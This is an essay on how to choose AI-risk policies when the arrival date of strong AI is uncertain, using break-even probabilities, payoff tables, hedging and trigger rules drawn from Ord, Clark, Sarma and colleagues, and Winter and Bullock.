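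Its failure also did not prevent later calls for restraint, such as the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. Nolan reports that, partly in response to the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

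## How should one choose when the date is unknown?

Someone can reasonably prepare for strong AI to arrive early without thinking it likely, just as people insure their houses although very few burn down. Whether to take an action depends on how much it would gain if strong AI comes soon, how much it would lose if strong AI comes late, and how likely each case is.

### The break-even probability

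Let *G* be the net gain from an action if strong AI comes soon, and *L* the net loss if it comes late. If *p* is the chance that it comes soon, the action is worth taking when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 1, the break-even probability is 1/11, or 9%. Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will be better than any expert before 2029. In his Forethought essay, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. Neither has short timelines, but both should favour an action with these payoffs.

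*G* has to be the net gain, because an action can do harm even if its supporters are right about the date. A careful AI company, for example, might make the race more dangerous. Suppose that if strong AI comes soon, the action has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Then *G* is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the break-even probability rises to 20%.

| Chance of backfiring if AI comes soon | Net gain (*G*) | Break-even probability |
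|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 8 | 11% |
| 20% | 6 | 14% |
| 30% | 4 | 20% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | No probability is high enough |

If a drastic action is as likely to do harm as good, even certainty that strong AI is about to arrive would not justify it. Anyone planning such an action may therefore learn more by studying how it could go wrong than by refining a forecast of when strong AI will arrive.

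Doctors use the same rule when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *G* and *H* with *L* gives the formula above.

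Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule works only if the probability and the payoffs are independent. Otherwise doctors may count the same thing twice, for instance when they define a disease by the event the treatment is supposed to prevent. A planner would make this mistake by letting *p* stand for the chance of an early AI catastrophe and then reducing *G* because early AI might be harmless. The rule also fails if the action changes the date. The founders of a new frontier company may make early arrival more likely, so they can't treat *p* as fixed.

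The revised medical model also allows for patients who care more about the harms of treatment than about its benefits. Many people similarly think it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one. If they count every harm double in the example with a 30% chance of backfiring, *G* falls from 4 to 1 and *L* rises from 1 to 2, which raises the break-even probability from 20% to 67%. For these people, the action is justified only if short timelines are likely.

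### Is it worse to prepare too little than too much?

Supporters of early action often say that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. Sarma and colleagues give both sides of this argument.

If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvised rules in a crisis. If it did not arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s would have paid for trained staff and testing laboratories somewhat early, but could use them in the meantime.

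On the other side, money spent on speculative dangers can't also go towards present ones. Premature rules may cost start-ups more than large companies, which can afford lawyers. They may also stop people from using AI for defence and block open-source developers, leaving power with a few leading companies. Unlike a disaster caused by too little preparation, these harms are easy to overlook, because they are spread widely and nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted.

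Bad rules can also be hard to remove. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another to correct the threshold.

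Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried about this in March 2025, in his newsletter *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). He imagines people dramatising a particular misuse of AI to get politicians' attention. If the misuse never happens, the politicians may ignore the next warning. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

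Lost credibility does more damage than wasted money because it makes later action less effective. Suppose a dramatic warning would do 10 units of good if strong AI came soon, but would destroy influence worth 5 units if it came late. The break-even probability of strong AI coming soon is then 5/15, or 33%, instead of 9%.

The argument from unequal costs can also exaggerate the benefit of preparing. A catastrophe may be a thousand times worse than the cost of preparing for it, but preparation is worth only the harm it prevents. If preparation costs 1 unit and reduces the chance of a 1,000-unit catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents 1 unit of harm on average, which only just covers its cost even if strong AI is certain to come soon.

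Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but rules out waiting for proof when the harm could be severe.

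DeepMind compromises by working on some risks now and putting off others until there is more evidence about the AI capabilities involved. It expects to foresee the postponed risks in time if safety research speeds up along with AI. This is a sensible way to avoid useless precautions, but if AI research accelerates as quickly as METR's findings suggest it might, the evidence may come too late to act on.

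The unequal consequences of acting too early and too late are a good reason to take cheap measures that would work, such as learning to test AI systems. They are a much weaker reason for strict rules or other steps that are hard to undo, since those could do lasting harm if strong AI came late.

### Can a tiny chance justify anything?

If the stakes are high enough, the break-even probability is close to zero. When *G* is one million and *L* is 1, it is about one in a million. Sarma and colleagues object that, taken to extremes, this kind of reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

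Winter and Bullock come close to that extreme. They argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on preparing to regulate AI. They think even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost. A cheap measure that greatly improved the transition to transformative AI might be worth that much, but one that had only some positive impact might not.

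Philosophers call the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism. According to Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, a fanatical theory ranks any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, above a guaranteed benefit. People who followed such a theory would give up real benefits for plans that would almost certainly fail, which seems like a good reason to reject it.

However, rejecting it is harder than it looks. Suppose someone is certain to live for one more happy year, and can swap that for a 99% chance of ten years, then for a 98% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and makes success only slightly less likely. After 1,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000.

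Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** the person gives up a certain reward for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous one.
- **Timidity:** at some point the person turns down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- **Non-transitivity:** the person may prefer each new gamble to the one before, but not the last to the first.

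Recklessness and timidity are both familiar from daily life. In *Summary*, Francis describes one person who runs out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and another who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because tomorrow's lottery ticket might win.

Since no theory avoids all three problems, a safety argument is not refuted just because it depends on a small chance of a large benefit. It also matters which probability is small. Any one donor usually has only a tiny chance of making the difference, even though most recent estimates give strong AI a more than tiny chance of coming soon.

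For example, suppose that strong AI has a 20% chance of coming soon, and that if it does, a $10 million gift would lower the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000. The gift then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of saving humanity. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 16,000 lives on average, at $625 each. The numbers are invented, but they show that a gift can be worthwhile without counting trillions of future people. Many such gifts together could also noticeably reduce the risk.

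The objection is much more serious when the case for acting depends on multiplying a tiny, guessed probability by enormous stakes. If trillions of future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them could outweigh any good people can do today, and so could an equal chance that the same action destroys them. The decision would then depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about using infinite stakes to defend strict precautions. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be as large as its risks.

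One reasonable test is to count only people alive today and use only probabilities supported by some evidence. If an action is still worthwhile, the objection does not apply to it. If not, it may still be right for someone who cares about future generations, but that person needs much better evidence that it will do more good than harm.

### Why beating inaction is not enough

The break-even formula compares an action with doing nothing, but people usually have other options. The payoffs below are invented to show how the comparison works.

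| Option | If strong AI comes soon | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated action, such as staking everything on one drastic plan | 10 | −4 |
| Robust action, such as training people to test AI systems | 5 | 2 |
| Waiting and saving the money | 0 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that strong AI comes soon, the expected payoffs are 14*p* − 4 for concentrated action, 3*p* + 2 for robust action and 3 − 3*p* for waiting.

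| Chance that strong AI comes soon | Concentrated | Robust | Waiting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 | Waiting |
| 20% | −1.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Robust |
| 40% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Robust |
| 60% | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 | Concentrated |
| 80% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 0.6 | Concentrated |

Robust action has a higher expected payoff than waiting once the chance of short timelines exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. Concentrated action has a higher expected payoff than robust action only above 6/11, or about 55%, although its expected payoff is positive above 4/14, or about 29%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% could therefore show correctly that concentrated action is better than nothing and still be wrong to choose it, because robust action has the higher expected payoff.

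The answer depends on the payoffs. If concentrated action lost only 1 unit in the late case, it would become the best option once the chance of strong AI coming soon reached 38%. If it also had a 30% chance of backfiring in the early case, as in the earlier example, its early payoff would fall from 10 to 4, and robust action would be better even if strong AI were certain to come soon.

People who don't want to assign any probability can instead compare how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The largest possible shortfall is 7 units for concentrated action, 10 for waiting and 5 for robust action. The cautious choice is therefore again robust action, though a new option or different payoffs could change that too.

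### Which actions are useful either way?

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers prioritize robust actions, which are worth taking whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. Their examples for governments include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking what they can do and setting up forums for international coordination.

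A timeline-contingent action is worth taking only if strong AI arrives within a certain period. The case for imposing strict safety rules immediately depends on it arriving soon, while the case for waiting to see what happens to jobs before helping workers depends on a later arrival. Sarma and colleagues don't reject such policies, but want decision-makers to be open about the timeline they are assuming and to review it as evidence arrives.

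In his 2025 essay, Clark made a similar distinction. Until then he had publicly supported only what he called "no regret" actions, such as independent testing of AI, better monitoring of its economic effects, stronger security at AI companies, and investment in chips and electricity. He was worried about going further and betting on short timelines, because of what might happen if they were wrong:

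| Action | How it could help if AI comes soon | What it could cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Hackers and disloyal employees have less chance of stealing models | Research slows down, and companies may abandon the measures because staff find them unbearable |
| Compulsory testing before release | Outsiders can look for imminent dangers | Development becomes harder, and the rules may provoke a backlash |
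| Publicising or demonstrating misuse | Politicians take the danger seriously | They ignore later warnings |

(Demonstrating a misuse could also give criminals ideas, whenever strong AI arrives.)

Yet Clark also thought that his no-regret actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems came in late 2026 or 2027. The main weakness of a purely robust strategy is that it may do too little if AI arrives early. In the three-option example, if robust action achieved less than about 1.4 units in the early case instead of 5, it would not be the best choice at any probability of early arrival, and a planner would have to choose between a drastic plan and waiting.

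Whether someone would regret an action also depends on their aims. More chips and electricity would probably speed up AI development, so someone who thinks it is going too fast might regret them whatever the date. Opinions about particular measures can also change. In 2025 Clark feared that compulsory testing would cause a backlash, but in November 2026 his chief executive, Amodei, asked Congress to require outside testing.

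Winter and Bullock's essay "Radical Optionality" sets out the most detailed robust programme. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but to prepare quickly to regulate AI well if that becomes necessary. Governments would require reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, set security standards and recruit people who understand the technology. Some of these measures would require very little work from companies. An abandoned US reporting rule, for example, would essentially have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

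Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations and accepts that the cost is modest compared with the potential benefits. However, he notes that a determined government can turn a limited power into a much more forceful one than its drafters imagined. Winter and Bullock share some of this concern, and leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to them to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

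Sarma and colleagues' strongest reason to start now is that governments need years to hire experts and design good rules. Because of that delay, an action that would work if strong AI arrived at any time between 2030 and 2050 may be almost useless if it arrives in 2027. They concede that many of their preparations might not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and advise people to start with whatever they can do quickly.

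### Hedging and long projects

Ord argues in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* that most people should not commit to either short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and many are unsure themselves, so he recommends a broad probability distribution over possible dates and plans that take the whole range seriously.

Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because it may not erupt. Waiting for certainty is no better, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are almost upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

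Planning only for the most likely period can be a mistake too. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord uses gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. (Kokotajlo now expects it sooner.) Anyone who planned only for the next term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord therefore recommends hedging: putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people are least ready for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival, though he can't be sure without knowing everything they are working on.

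People who focus on short timelines may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a field, training students or writing a book. Ord once thought it was too late for him to write another book, since it would need about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of coming within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later.

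The size of this reduction depends on the forecast. The forecaster with the 100 lottery tickets dated 57 of them 2031 or earlier, so for that person a five-year project keeps only 43% of its value. A one-year project keeps 90%, and a ten-year project keeps 24%. To be a better choice than the one-year project, the five-year project would have to be about 2.1 times as good, and the ten-year project almost four times as good.

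These ratios leave out other differences between the projects. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The calculation also counts an unfinished project as worthless, although a student may do useful research before graduating.

Even so, long projects can be many times better than short ones. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks the organization has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years should choose it about half the time, even after allowing for AI timelines. People with shorter timelines than his should choose such options less often.

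Ord advises people to hedge against late arrival by being less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments, since those leaders may no longer be in charge by 2035. He also thinks people should spend less time on the daily news about which AI company is ahead.

### Should some event trigger the drastic plan?

A planner can take robust actions now and switch to a stronger plan if AI reaches some agreed level. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans based on long timelines if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is about half the second threshold, though the company may not be measuring quite the same thing.

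They are much more doubtful about "trip wires" that would automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people disagree about what it means when AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They recommend using such milestones to reassess plans, without committing to a fixed response.

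Whether a trigger helps depends on how often it gives a false alarm. With the same invented payoffs and a 40% chance that strong AI comes soon, robust action alone is worth 3.2 units. Suppose the planner also prepares a drastic plan to use if a warning sign appears. If strong AI is coming soon, the sign has a 70% chance of appearing in time. The planner gains 8 units if it does, instead of the original 10, because the plan starts late, and still gains 5 if it doesn't.

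If strong AI arrives late, the planner gains 2 units unless a false alarm sets off the drastic plan, which loses 4. With a 10% chance of a false alarm, the whole strategy is worth 3.7 units, clearly better than robust action alone. With a 30% chance, it is worth only 3.0, less than robust action alone. In this example, the trigger stops being useful when the chance of a false alarm passes about 23%.

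Companies and campaigners may also dispute whether a warning sign has appeared. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Such doubts cause fewer problems when a rule requires a review than when it requires action.

Laws can contain triggers too. Winter and Bullock support rules that apply only once some condition is met, but they would usually let an agency update the definitions, since an agency can do so faster than a legislature. This gives elected politicians less control over the rules.

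The right trigger depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should take effect as soon as a laboratory system shows a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can mostly wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages, but governments need to build the programmes in advance. Support for research should stay steady, because starting and stopping it with each new forecast would waste money.

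### How much should plans depend on forecasts?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people who want to reduce AI risk spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, most updates make no difference to someone with a strong plan, and a plan that has to change with every new model was probably too fragile. She has seen people abandon promising projects because their work might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project that turned out to be worse. They forgot that the first project would have done some good along the way, and that strong AI might come later than their median date.

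The example with three options partly supports her. A planner who moves from 25% to 45% should choose robust action both times. One who moves from 50% to 60% crosses the threshold for switching to the drastic plan, but gains only 0.6 units by switching. Larger changes do matter, because at 80%, staying with robust action would give up 2.8 of a possible 7.2 units.

Elmore's proposal, an indefinite pause on frontier AI, depends on the date more than she suggests. It doesn't rely on a particular forecast of AI's abilities, but a pause that starts many years too early has greater downsides and achieves less. One reader replied that forecasts have persuaded people in government to take AI seriously when they would otherwise have worked on other problems. Elmore answered that precise dates invite arguments about the forecast and cause panic. Both could be right about different audiences, but neither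 offered evidence of how most people react.

Mowshowitz sets a stricter standard. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, because superintelligence might arrive that year, or if it assumes that the decisive events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A donor who gives away everything by the end of next year would fail this test, as would a campaign for a treaty that can't achieve anything before 2035.

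This is good advice for people with only one chance to act, such as a government choosing its whole AI policy. But applied to every project, it would rule out both Ord's book, which is worth writing even though it would come too late in some cases, and an emergency project that is useful only in 2027. Different people can prepare for different dates, as long as somebody covers each date.

Preparing for superintelligence in 2027 is harder than preparing for it to arrive later. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make it likely to go well if someone built it that year, and he concludes that people need more time.
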